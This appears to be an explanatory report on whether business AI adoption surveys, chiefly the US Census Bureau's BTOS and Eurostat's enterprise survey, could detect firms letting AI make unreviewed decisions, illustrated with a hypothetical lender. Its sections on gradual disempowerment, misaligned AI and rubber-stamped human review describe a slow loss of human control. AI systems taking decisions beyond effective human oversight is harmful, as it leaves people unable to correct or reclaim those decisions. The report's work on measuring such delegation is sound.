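# AI adoption surveys as early-warning panels for the delegation of decisions to AI

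## What would a survey have to ask to detect delegation?

AI adoption surveys measure how many firms or people use artificial intelligence. Statistical offices run the largest ones. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes results from a survey of enterprises. Central banks and researchers survey executives and workers. AI developers also compile usage indices, which are statistics from their own records on how customers use their products.

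AI adoption surveys track the spread of AI. With the right questions, they could in principle also warn when organisations stop using AI as a tool and begin to let it make decisions that nobody checks.

### Definitions

Adoption means that a firm or person reports having used AI at least once within a stated period.

AI use is augmentation when AI helps a person who still does the task, and automation when AI does the task with little or no human input. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, similarly defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Neither definition of automation requires the task to involve a consequential decision. For example, software that transcribes phone calls overnight is automation, but it makes no consequential decisions for the callers.

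Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that takes effect without a person reviewing it first. A manager who reads a monthly sample of an AI system's refusals is checking the system but has still delegated the decisions, because the applicants received their refusal letters before the review.

A company can automate much of its work without delegating its decisions to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, each of which a developer can hand to AI agents (systems that take a sequence of actions with software tools to reach a goal). Relying largely on companies' voluntary disclosures, it reports that AI agents write over 90% of the code that the developer Anthropic merges into its codebase. People still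 make the consequential go/no-go decisions at such companies, such as whether to deploy a model.

A firm can also delegate a decision to AI while people do nearly all the work. For example, a clerk may interview an applicant, collect the documents and type forty fields into a form, after which a model returns a yes or no that binds the firm. A firm can even delegate decisions without reporting AI adoption, if it buys them from a supplier and the person who fills in the questionnaire does not think of that service as AI.

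### An example: four ways for a lender to use AI

Take a hypothetical lender that serves small businesses and brings in AI step by step.

At first a language model reads each applicant's accounts and drafts the credit memo, the document that sets out the borrower's finances and the risks of the loan. A loan officer reads the memo, checks anything that looks odd, and decides. Next, the model adds a recommendation to approve or decline, and the officer signs it. Later the lender lets the model decide loans under $10,000 without an officer. In the end the model decides every loan. The lender hasn't replaced the officers who left, and no remaining employee could judge a borrower from a set of accounts.

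| What the AI does | Answer to "do you use AI?" | Does a person review the decision before it takes effect? | Could the staff take the decisions back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts credit memos | Yes | Yes, an officer makes it | Yes |
| Recommends a decision that an officer signs | Yes | On paper; in practice it depends on the officer | Yes, while officers stay in practice |
| Decides small loans alone | Yes | Not for small loans | Yes, officers still judge the larger ones |
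| Decides all loans | Yes | No | No |

An organization that uses AI gives the same answer to the adoption question however much decision-making it delegates. Asking how many employees use AI could be even more misleading, because the number may fall once delegation is complete and the officers who worked with the model have left.

Delegation is hard to detect when an officer still signs each file. An officer who signs 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) summarises a distinction economists have drawn since Aghion and Tirole (1997) between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal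 sign-off. So the lender has delegated the decision if its officers sign files unread, whatever the procedures manual says, but not if they review what they sign. The person at head office who answers the survey may not know which they do.

### Five tests

Five questions would tell the lender's arrangements apart. They also serve as tests for any survey, index or log:

1. Does it name the decision?
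2. Does it ask whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect?
3. Does it ask how often people change the outcome?
4. Does it ask what is at stake?
5. Does it ask whether the firm could take the decision back?

To pass the first test, a question has to name the act, which for the lender is approving or declining a loan. A question about AI in a business function (an area of a firm's work, such as finance or hiring) is too broad, because the lender would say yes to "AI in lending" from the day of the first draft memo. Asking how autonomous a firm's AI is does not help either. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it carries them out. A firm can truthfully call its system highly autonomous even if the system may only reorder office supplies.

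The second test is when review happens. A lender that audits a sample of decisions once a month can answer yes to "Is there human oversight?" *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could fail at the scale of a civilisation, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, and notes that permission to act directly removes an opportunity for prior review. For review to be worthwhile, it says, reviewers need adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. Routine approval without scrutiny offers little protection. A yes to the oversight question therefore doesn't show whether an approval signed in eight minutes met those conditions.

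This is why a survey should ask how often people change the outcome. Suppose the officers alter 12 recommendations in every 100 in the first year and 1 in 100 in the third. The model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reviewing its recommendations. The override rate alone does not show which, so a survey that treated a low rate as proof of delegation would penalise firms with good models.

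Pistillo and colleagues propose testing human review by planting deliberately flawed proposals among those sent to people for approval and measuring the share they override. They designed the test for AI companies, but other firms could use it. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often they spot them. The lender could put an obviously flawed file on each officer's desk once a month. The results would probably overstate how often reviewers catch flaws, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. Survey designers could ask firms whether they run such tests and what they found.

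A survey would have to ask about stakes because the same lender can look very different depending on what the survey counts. If loans under $10,000 make up 80% of applications and 15% of the money lent, a model that decides only those loans on its own makes most of the decisions but controls little of the lending. Dollar amounts can also understate the stakes, since refusing a $9,000 loan may close a shop. Pistillo and colleagues focus on AI companies' decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, and suggest that each company list the ones it reserves for people. A survey could ask other firms for the same list and record whether it gets shorter from one year to the next, without data on loan volumes.

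The last test is whether the lender can reverse the arrangement as a whole. An applicant may be able to appeal a single loan decision even if the lender has nobody who could take over the lending work. *Behavioural feasible set* identifies a premise common to several theories of how organisations delegate, that the organisation sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. This premise has failed at the lender without officers, because its board can vote to return lending decisions to people but has nobody to make them.

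Staff can lose skill well before that point. *From Automation to Augmentation* describes an economic model in which a firm may hold back from delegating to AI even when the AI performs better, because delegation weakens the employee's incentive to invest in judgment. A survey could ask, "If this system were unavailable for a month, could your present staff make these decisions?" Respondents will tend to be optimistic unless their firm has tried working without the system.

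### The levels-of-automation scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate. It divides them into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each type to a different degree.

The degrees for choosing and acting follow a ten-level scale that Sheridan had earlier drawn up with Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, and at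 level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

When the lender's model drafts memos, it automates the acquisition and analysis of information, and the choice stays at level 1. If the model also recommends a decision and a person signs it, the choice moves to level 5, provided the signature releases the money. If the model decides alone, the choice is at level 7 or above.

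Delegation begins around level 6, but a decision at that level may or may not be delegated. Suppose a loan goes out unless the officer objects within 24 hours. She might open the file and review the decision, or the time might run out without anyone having looked at it. The software setting is the same in both cases, so a survey that asked only about the setting would miss the difference.

The scale therefore covers the first two tests reasonably well, because its user must specify which function is being rated and whether the human comes before or after the act. Its levels do not record how often people intervene, how much is at stake, or whether anyone could resume the work. For a $5,000 loan, a lender that has kept loan officers for large loans and a lender that has no loan officers can both be at level 7. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised that automation changes what people do rather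 than simply replacing them, but a level number does not record that change.

The scale also doesn't fit a whole firm, because it describes one function of one system and a firm may run dozens of systems. A firm could not sensibly answer the question "What level of automation has your firm reached?" Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

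### Why anyone wants the measure

Much of the interest comes from the 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues about "gradual disempowerment", which describes a slow loss of human control rather than the sudden one in most accounts of AI catastrophe. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, human influence over the economy, culture and politics erodes as AI systems become more capable than human experts. People lose their jobs and their roles in economic decision-making, institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and the change eventually becomes effectively irreversible.

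The lender example shows why such a process would be hard to notice. Each step is small and saves the lender money, and a rival that answers applicants in seconds gives it a reason to take the next one. The argument is about total delegation across all firms, which no single firm sees. Surveys are among the few instruments that could measure it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its writer calls "very rough", raises a serious objection. It argues that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people intend, or end with a few people holding power rather than with everyone disempowered. If the AI is aligned, handing decisions to it could be a very good outcome, because human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. If the lender's model turns away fewer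 sound borrowers than the officers did, for example, more delegation means better lending.

In the discussion thread *Also very rough response*, one of the argument's defenders asked why formal power should keep translating into real power, and pointed to the United Kingdom, where officials do many things in the name of a King who has little say in them. The defender argued that if government AI systems serve the institution and not the people nominally in charge of it, those people will end up rubber-stamping decisions. Another participant objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion, a beheading and the threat of more violence, rather than gradually and unnoticed.

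The objection is right that a count of delegated decisions is not a count of harms, so a rising figure should not be read as damage done. The count is still useful, including to people who expect society to correct itself. The same essay argues that a gradual risk is less urgent because people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, but this holds only if somebody is tracking the risk. Jedlička makes a different complaint, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk and leave out opposition and conflict. But people who might oppose handing lending, hiring or benefits decisions to AI also have to find out that it is happening.

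### Sentinel panels and leading indicators

A broad survey samples a whole economy thinly, so it is poor at detecting a change that starts in a few places. Public health has an alternative called a sentinel panel, a small, fixed group of sites that observers watch often and closely because they expect change to appear there first.

In influenza surveillance, the standard example, a limited number of clinics report each week how many patients come in with flu-like illness. WHO's *Surveillance meeting Istanbul Summary report* (2012) describes this as the most efficient system for routine monitoring of influenza, because it yields timely, high-quality data from few sites. The clinics all count the same thing, which WHO's *Global Influenza Programme* defines as an acute respiratory infection with a measured fever of at least 38°C and a cough, with onset within the last ten days. A doctor can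 apply this definition with a thermometer and two questions, without knowing which virus the patient has.

A panel for delegation would need a case definition just as plain. For lenders, it might be "a loan approved or declined before any employee opened the file". Sentinel systems work badly for rare conditions and for outbreaks far from the chosen sites, and the panel would have the same weakness. A panel of lenders would not detect a hospital that lets software decide which patients to see first.

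The panel also has to choose its leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome does. Suppose the outcome is the lender's final state, in which the model decides everything and no employee could take over. Earlier changes might appear in the dollar limit below which the model decides alone, the override rate, the minutes an officer spends on a file, and the number of employees who have judged a loan unaided in the past quarter.

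Adoption changes earlier than any of the indicators above, but it is a poor warning because a lender's answer switches to yes with the first AI-drafted memo and stays there, whether or not the lender later hands over its decisions. A useful indicator has to behave differently for lenders that go on to delegate and lenders that don't, and the figures have to come out while there is still time to act on them. The example makes the candidates above plausible, but showing that one of them changes before firms delegate would require observing the same firms repeatedly, including some that went on to delegate.

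Pistillo and colleagues suggest one such signal for AI companies, which is how long people take to review and fix the problems that automated monitors flag. When a surge of flags lengthens that time, human review is under strain. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could handle about 50 a week, the backlog would last nearly two years. The lender's equivalent is the pile of recommendations waiting for a signature. Growth in the pile is visible before the manager responds to it, whether by hiring more officers or by raising the limit below which the model decides alone.

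## What does the US Census Bureau's business survey measure?

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the main source of figures on how many American firms use AI. Most of its questions are about business conditions such as revenue, prices, staffing and deliveries. The US Census Bureau added questions about AI in September 2023, and in the winter of 2025–26 it ran its second AI supplement, a longer set of questions.

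The Bureau turned to BTOS because it is fast. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that results from the older Annual Business Survey often describe the world of two years earlier, and that the first large language models came out shortly after the Bureau's economists had finished analysing that survey's questions on automation. The paper also notes that a quick survey needs fewer and simpler questions, and so may miss subtleties. One such subtlety is whether a person reviews an AI system's decision before it takes effect.

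### How the survey works

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of roughly 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It invites one panel to answer online every two weeks, so each panel is invited every 12 weeks. The Bureau publishes results every two weeks. A business gets four or five invitations before the Bureau replaces the entire sample, and then stays out of the sample for at least a year.

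BTOS rotates businesses out of its sample, whereas a sentinel panel keeps the same sites for as long as monitoring continues. If the hypothetical lender had entered the sample in July 2025, the Bureau could have followed it for about twelve months. A lender might take several years to move from AI-drafted memos to loans that no officer sees, so the Bureau would usually observe only one stage of that change.

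The survey covers employer businesses of every size but excludes some, including farms. It also excludes public administration, so its data can't show whether a benefits agency lets software turn down claimants.

Each business sends in one form for the whole company. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) tells respondents to include all domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions, and says estimates are acceptable and encouraged. A bank with a mortgage arm, a credit card business and 300 branches therefore gives a single yes or no about AI in customer service. The person filling in the form may know a lot about one of those businesses and very little about the others.

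The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that around 10% of the sample, or some 117,000 businesses, responded during the 2025–26 supplement. The Bureau reweights the answers so that states, sectors and three size classes have their proper share. The top size class starts at 20 employees, so the weighting treats firms with 25 and 25,000 employees alike if they are in the same state and sector. It also can't correct for anything outside those categories, so the published rates will be off if firms that have handed a lot of work to AI are more or less inclined to respond than otherwise similar firms.

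### The new question of November 2025

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked each firm in BTOS whether it had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since November 17, 2025, the Bureau has asked whether the firm used AI "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and should answer yes to the new one.

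Dinlersoz and colleagues report that, under the old wording, adoption rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 and nearly 9.5% in May 2025. The rate had reached about 10% by late 2025, then jumped to 17% with the new wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which covered AI in marketing, administration and finance that the old one had left out.

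The Bureau had framed the original question around production to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It uses cognitive testing, in which interviewers check how respondents understand draft survey questions. Questions about AI are easy to misunderstand. Dinlersoz and colleagues note that some firms use AI without knowing it and that others don't count incidental use.

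The result is a series break, a jump in a statistic caused by a change in the question. The Bureau also collected no BTOS data for October 6 to November 16, 2025, because the federal government had shut down on October 1. Some firms presumably adopted AI in those six weeks, so the jump mixes their adoption with the effect of the new wording. The Bureau could have separated the two by asking the same firms both questions for a few rounds. The figures before and after the gap belong to different series, and a chart that joins them shows a false surge.

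Under the new wording, the rate moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, and was 19.8% in the two weeks to May 3. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the BTOS rate of 18% for December with 78% from a survey of executives that weights each firm by its number of employees. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on who answers and how the survey weights them.

Adoption also varies widely between firms. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. In finance and insurance, the hypothetical lender's sector, the rate was 33.9%, with no statistically significant change since December. That rate would have been the same even if half of the lenders already using AI had begun to let it approve loans during those months.

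### What the AI supplement asks

The supplement went to all six panels between November 17, 2025, and February 8, 2026, so each business in the sample could answer it once. The questionnaire defines AI as systems able to perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as decision-making", and its examples include voice recognition, "decision making systems" and data analytics. The Bureau therefore counts software that makes decisions as AI. But a firm that uses such software gives the same "yes" as one that only uses AI for transcription, and no later item distinguishes them.

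At the start of the supplement, firms report whether they used AI in the last six months in each of 15 business functions, including finance and accounting, customer service, human resources, legal and compliance, and the provision of services. A yes for human resources could mean either that a manager used a chatbot to tidy up a job advertisement or that software rejected 4,000 applicants overnight.

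Firms that report using AI in a business function then report what it did. They can tick that AI performed a task previously done by an employee, that it supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, that it introduced a new task, or none of these. Of the survey's questions, this one comes closest to distinguishing automation from augmentation.

Suppose a lender's model now writes the credit memos that analysts used to write. The lender ticks the box for a task previously done by an employee, even though an officer still makes every decision. Later, the model recommends a decision and an officer signs it, so the lender would naturally choose "supplement or enhance". It would naturally choose the same answer if the officers had stopped opening the files, because on paper an employee still performs the task. The lender would then have delegated its decisions, but its answer would count as augmentation.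 When the model later decides small loans alone, the lender ticks the first box again.

Two kinds of firm would tick neither of the boxes about employees' tasks. A lender founded last year that has always used a model to approve loans never had an employee do the job. An older lender may have used a simple scoring program to decide small loans for years before replacing it with an AI model. The supplement has an item for the second case, on whether AI took over operations from existing software or equipment, but a yes could equally refer to a spam filter.

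Firms that say AI took over employees' tasks must also say whether it took over a small, moderate or large number. The questionnaire doesn't define these amounts. A more serious problem is that the question counts tasks regardless of their importance. Deciding loan applications is one task, so a lender whose model decides every loan and does nothing else could truthfully answer "a small number", while a firm that automated forty clerical tasks would answer "a large number".

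Other questions cover whether AI increased, decreased or did not change total employment, and what the firm changed in order to use AI. The listed changes include training staff, buying cloud storage and developing new workflows. New workflows could involve either adding a human check or removing one.

Every firm, including those that reported no AI in any function, is asked whether its employees used AI, and then generative AI, "to assist" in their work. Because of that wording, the answers can only record people using AI as a tool. The listed tasks, such as writing, summarising, coding and customer support, don't include making decisions.

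The last part covers the next six months, and firms that don't plan to use AI give their reasons. They can choose cost, immature technology, privacy, bias, regulation and several other reasons. The list has no option for wanting people to make the firm's decisions, so a firm with that reason would have to write it in under "other".

In an earlier supplement, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they expected AI to take over employees' tasks in the next six months. That question would have been useful for early warning, but the 2025–26 questionnaire asks only which functions firms expect to use AI in.

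### The five tests

BTOS fails all five of the tests for detecting delegation, though by different margins.

The survey doesn't mention any specific decisions, and the closest term it uses is "task". Adding a few decisions, such as approving a loan or rejecting a job applicant, would take up little space on a form that already lists 15 functions twice.

The supplement has no questions about human review or how often people change an outcome. A firm where officers overturn a third of the model's recommendations would return the same form as one where they overturn none.

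The survey gives only indirect evidence of how much is at stake when a firm uses AI. An analyst could rank firms by the functions where they use it, since AI in human resources or legal work is more likely to affect someone's livelihood than AI in public relations. The ranking would be crude, because most work in any function is routine.

The employment question gives only weak evidence of whether a firm could return decisions from AI to people. A lender that reports a fall in employment because of AI may have lost staff who knew how to judge a borrower. But the question covers total employment, so a lender that let all twelve of its loan officers go and hired twelve salespeople would have nobody left to judge loans and would still correctly answer "did not change".

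The form ends with a box for remarks of up to 500 characters. A respondent could use it to explain that an AI model now decides small loans by itself, but the Census Bureau cannot count on respondents to volunteer information that the questions don't cover.

### What firms reported

Bonney and colleagues analysed the supplement and found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. Workers had used AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, which accounted for 41% of employment. Part of the difference may arise because the question about workers goes back six months. But Bonney and colleagues also found that workers in some firms use AI without the firm formally adopting it, and that some firms adopt AI without workers using it in their tasks.

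Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers used generative AI mainly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

The most quoted result, that 66% of firms use AI only to augment tasks, is based only on firms that reported some effect on workers' tasks, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, a technology news article that presents the Census results alongside a developer's usage data. The figure therefore excludes firms that use AI but saw no such effect, and the large majority that don't use AI at all. Each of the other headline figures also has its own base.

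| Result | Figure | Share of which firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in a function in the past two weeks | 18% | All firms |
| Workers used AI in their tasks | 23% | All firms |
| Used AI in three or fewer functions | 57% | Firms that use AI |
| Used AI only to augment tasks | 66% | Firms reporting an effect on workers' tasks |
| Replaced only a small number of tasks | 71% | Firms that replaced tasks |
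| Replaced existing software or equipment | 16% | Firms that use AI |
| Changed employment because of AI, up or down | About 5% | Firms that use AI |
| Reduced employment because of AI | 2% | Firms that use AI |

Two per cent of 18% is 0.36%, so about four in every thousand of all firms have cut employment because of AI.

"Augment only" here means that a respondent ticked "supplement or enhance" and neither of the other effects. The figure is good evidence that most firms see AI as helping their employees, but weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because the group would include a firm where an officer signs AI-produced files without reading them.

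Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report a decrease in employment if they had put AI into more functions and had invested more in operating it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link with wider use by individual workers. They don't interpret these results as causal, but the pattern fits the lender example, because a model built into the approval process can replace loan officers, while giving each officer a chatbot keeps them in place. If BTOS can detect delegation at all, the number of functions that use AI is a more promising indicator than the number of workers with a chatbot.

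Survey results can count each firm equally or weight firms by employment, but neither method measures how many decisions a firm makes. Equal weighting gives a ten-person lender the same influence as a national bank that decides two million applications a year. Weighting by employment partly corrects this, but a firm that replaces staff with AI counts for less as its workforce shrinks.

### How many firms have replaced more than a few tasks?

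For early warning, an obvious figure to take from the supplement is the share of all firms in which AI has taken over more than a small number of employees' tasks. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number, so 29% replaced a moderate or large number. Converting this to a share of all firms also requires knowing how many replaced any tasks, and the sources are imprecise about that.

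Jarmin (2026), in a set of Census Bureau slides titled *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, puts the share at "about 1 in 4 firms" but doesn't say which firms it is a share of. It is very unlikely to be all firms, since only 18% had used AI in any function in the previous two weeks. For the 2023–24 supplement, Dinlersoz and colleagues report about one quarter of the businesses that use AI. Jarmin drew on both supplements, so his figure may also be a share of businesses that use AI, or of the narrower group that reported an effect on workers' tasks.

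The answer depends on which group is meant. The narrower reading also requires assuming how many AI users reported an effect, and the table gives results for two assumptions.

| "One in four" refers to | Share of all firms that replaced any tasks | Share that replaced more than a small number |
|---|---|---|
| All firms that use AI | 18% × 25% = 4.5% | 4.5% × 29% = 1.3% |
| Firms reporting an effect, if two thirds of users did | 12% × 25% = 3% | 3% × 29% = 0.9% |
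| Firms reporting an effect, if half of users did | 9% × 25% = 2.3% | 2.3% × 29% = 0.7% |

If 2% to 3% of all firms have replaced tasks, under 1% have replaced more than a small number. If the true figure is 4.5%, the share is slightly over 1%. It passes 1% when about 3.4% of firms have replaced tasks. A rough upper limit is 1.8%, which assumes that AI had some effect on tasks at every firm that uses it, and that the 34% of affected firms that did more than augment tasks all replaced tasks rather than created new ones. These calculations combine a two-week rate of AI use with answers about the past six months, so the decimals are unreliable and about one firm in a hundred is a fair estimate.

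The survey can measure a share that small nationally. One per cent of 117,000 respondents is 1,170 businesses, and if the respondents were a simple random sample, the margin of error at 90% confidence would be about 0.05 percentage points. Non-response is a much bigger worry. If 1% of the firms that answered and 2% of those that didn't had replaced many tasks, then with a 10% response rate the true share would be 1.9%, almost double the estimate. The margin of error would not reflect that difference.

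The survey is less able to measure small groups, where a change that starts in a few places would first show. The Bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate. For a share p among n respondents in a simple random sample, the ratio of standard error to estimate is √((1 − p)/(pn)). When p is 1%, this ratio exceeds one half if n is below about 400. At the supplement's response rate, a single two-week panel yields around 19,500 answers, or about 375 for an average state, so the Bureau would often withhold a state's estimate for a practice found in 1% of firms. The Bureau pools all six panels for the supplement, which solves this problem but delays the results. The 2025–26 results came out on April 23, 2026, more than five months after collection began.

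If a business operates in more than one sector, the Bureau counts it in the national total but not in the total for any sector. A retailer with its own lending arm would therefore be missing from the figures for finance.

The 1% figure suggests that large-scale replacement of employees' tasks was rare in American firms in early 2026, at least as the firms themselves saw it. It is not an estimate of delegation, or even an upper limit on it. A lender that uses AI only to decide every loan falls outside the 1%, because it replaced a single task. The 1% also includes firms that automated work such as filing, invoicing and transcription but may have delegated no decisions. A sharp rise in the figure would be a reason to look more closely at which tasks AI had taken over.

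### Changes proposed in 2026

Before adding a question to BTOS, the Bureau must submit the survey to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for approval and invite public comment, partly to limit the burden on respondents. *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the U.S. Census Bureau's notice of an earlier revision, describes these requirements.

The Bureau began a new round of this process in 2026. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of the Federal Register notice, describes a plan to repeat the AI supplement with minor changes and to move three AI items into the core questionnaire, which goes out every two weeks. The items cover generative AI, the effect of AI on the total number of employees, and, in a new question, the effect of AI on new employees. The Bureau is also considering whether to publish supplement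 results more than once a year. When Learn Laws published its summary on September 9, the proposals were in a final 30-day comment period and still needed OMB's approval.

None of the three items measures who makes decisions, but the one on new employees could give early warning. A lender that plans to have a model make its loan decisions has little reason to train young loan officers. It may stop hiring them well before it dismisses anyone, so a fall in hiring could appear before a fall in employment. After a few years without recruits, the lender will also have fewer people able to take the work back. A fall in hiring would be an ambiguous sign, since firms also stop hiring when business is bad, and the item as Learn Laws describes it does not separate people who make decisions from other employees.

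To limit the burden, only firms that report using AI would see the new core questions. That is sensible for most purposes, but it would miss firms that use AI without recognizing it as AI. For example, a lender that buys its loan approvals from an outside supplier, and doesn't think of the service as AI, would answer no at the start and not see the questions about its staff.

The repeat of the supplement matters more for measuring change. With the same wording in two rounds, analysts could see whether the share of task-replacing firms that replaced more than a small number of tasks had risen from 29%. But the two rounds would use different samples, so if the share rose, analysts could not tell whether firms that once used AI as an aid had started replacing their employees' tasks or whether firms new to AI had done so from the start.

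## What does Eurostat's enterprise survey measure?

The European Union's figures on AI in business come from its annual survey on ICT (information and communication technologies) usage and e-commerce in enterprises, which also covers topics such as internet access, online sales and cloud computing. The survey is slower than BTOS but more specific about the kinds of AI a firm uses, and two of the kinds it lists involve decisions.

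### How the survey works

Eurostat draws up a model questionnaire each year, and national statistical offices use it to survey firms in their own countries. In 2025 they sampled 157,000 of the EU's roughly 1.53 million enterprises with at least ten employees and self-employed people, according to Eurostat (2025). Countries can choose to include smaller firms.

Countries differ on whether firms must answer the survey. Luxembourg can fine a firm up to €2,500 for refusing, according to the *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025) from STATEC, its statistical office. Austrian firms can decline, and 62% of those sampled in 2025 took part, according to Statistik Austria's report on AI use, *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026).

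STATEC addresses its form to the ICT manager or a senior colleague in the ICT department. That person probably knows what software the firm runs, but may not know whether recruiters still open applications that the software marks as unsuitable. When a firm leaves a question blank, Statistik Austria follows up by phone or email, and if that fails it records "no" or "not applicable". If the survey asked whether AI makes decisions that nobody reviews, Statistik Austria would record "no" for some firms whose managers didn't know the answer, and the results would understate delegation.

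Eurostat counts each firm equally in its AI results. Since 83% of the firms have fewer than 50 employees, the headline rate mostly reflects AI use among small businesses. In Austria, 26% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 68% of those with 250 or more.

Eurostat publishes the results once a year, in December or January. Suppose a firm answered in February 2025 and began letting software reject job applicants that March. Even if the survey included a question about this, the change could not appear in the results until about December 2026.

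Eurostat receives only national totals, so it cannot follow a firm from one year to the next, but some national offices could. Statistik Austria draws a new sample every year but includes every firm with at least 250 employees, so it contacts the same large firms each year. About two thirds of them responded in 2025. BTOS keeps a business for about a year, so the Austrian survey is closer to a sentinel panel, at least for large firms.

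### Results since 2021

The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that used AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Almost all of the growth came after 2023, when the rate was still 8.1%, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a telecoms company's digest of Eurostat's results. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the 2024 rate as 13.5%. The series has no figure for 2022.

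Denmark had the highest rate in 2025, at 42%, followed by Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%). Romania had the lowest, at 5.2%, below Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%).

National adoption rates can move oddly. Denmark's was 24% in 2021, 15% in 2023 and 28% in 2024. A change in measurement seems the more likely explanation, because it is hard to believe that more than a third of the Danish firms using AI gave it up in two years and then returned. Eurostat warns that differences in translation, question routing and the treatment of non-response can make some countries' results less comparable. Anyone using the survey for early warning would need to check the national questionnaire before reacting to a jump in one country.

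The list of technologies also grew from seven to eight in 2025, when Eurostat added AI that generates pictures, video and sound. This could have caused a series break, but Statistik Austria calculated that Austria's rate would have been 28.9% without the new item, instead of 29.9%. The addition explains about one percentage point of a rise of almost ten points. The office could calculate this because it had kept the seven older items, whereas the Census Bureau had replaced its question.

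### The two items about decisions

The questionnaire defines AI as systems that use techniques such as machine learning to handle data, "for example to make predictions, recommendations, or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy". This definition covers AI that gives advice as well as AI that makes decisions, but the questionnaire has no question about how autonomous a firm's systems are.

A firm counts as an AI user if it uses at least one of the eight technologies. The table gives the 2025 results for Austria, where 29.9% of firms used AI. The last column shows each share of AI users multiplied by that rate.

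| What the AI does | Share of Austrian firms that use AI | Share of all Austrian firms |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses written language | 73.2% | 21.9% |
| Generates text, speech or program code | 51.0% | 15.2% |
| Generates pictures, video or sound | 43.7% | 13.1% |
| Converts speech into machine-readable form | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| Analyses data with machine learning | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| Automates workflows or assists in decision-making | 21.5% | 6.4% |
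| Recognises objects or people in images | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Moves machines by autonomous decisions | 5.2% | 1.6% |

Across the EU, both items about decisions are less common than text analysis, which 11.8% of firms used in 2025. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* lists speech recognition as the third most common technology in 2024, at 4.8% of EU firms, so neither item can have exceeded 4.8% that year.

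The first of the two covers AI "automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making". The form's example is robotic process automation, which is software that does a clerk's routine computer work.

Three hypothetical staffing agencies could use AI in different ways and all answer yes when the survey asks whether they use it. The first automates a task by having AI copy applications from an inbox into a database. The second uses AI to augment a recruiter, who reads every application before choosing but sees the applicants ranked by AI. The third delegates decisions to AI, letting it reject the bottom half of applicants and send the refusals overnight. If the second agency adopted the third's method, its answer would still be yes.

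If Eurostat split the item at the word "or", the second agency would answer differently from the first and third, but those two would still give the same answers. To identify the third, Eurostat would need to add an item on AI decisions that take effect before a person reviews them.

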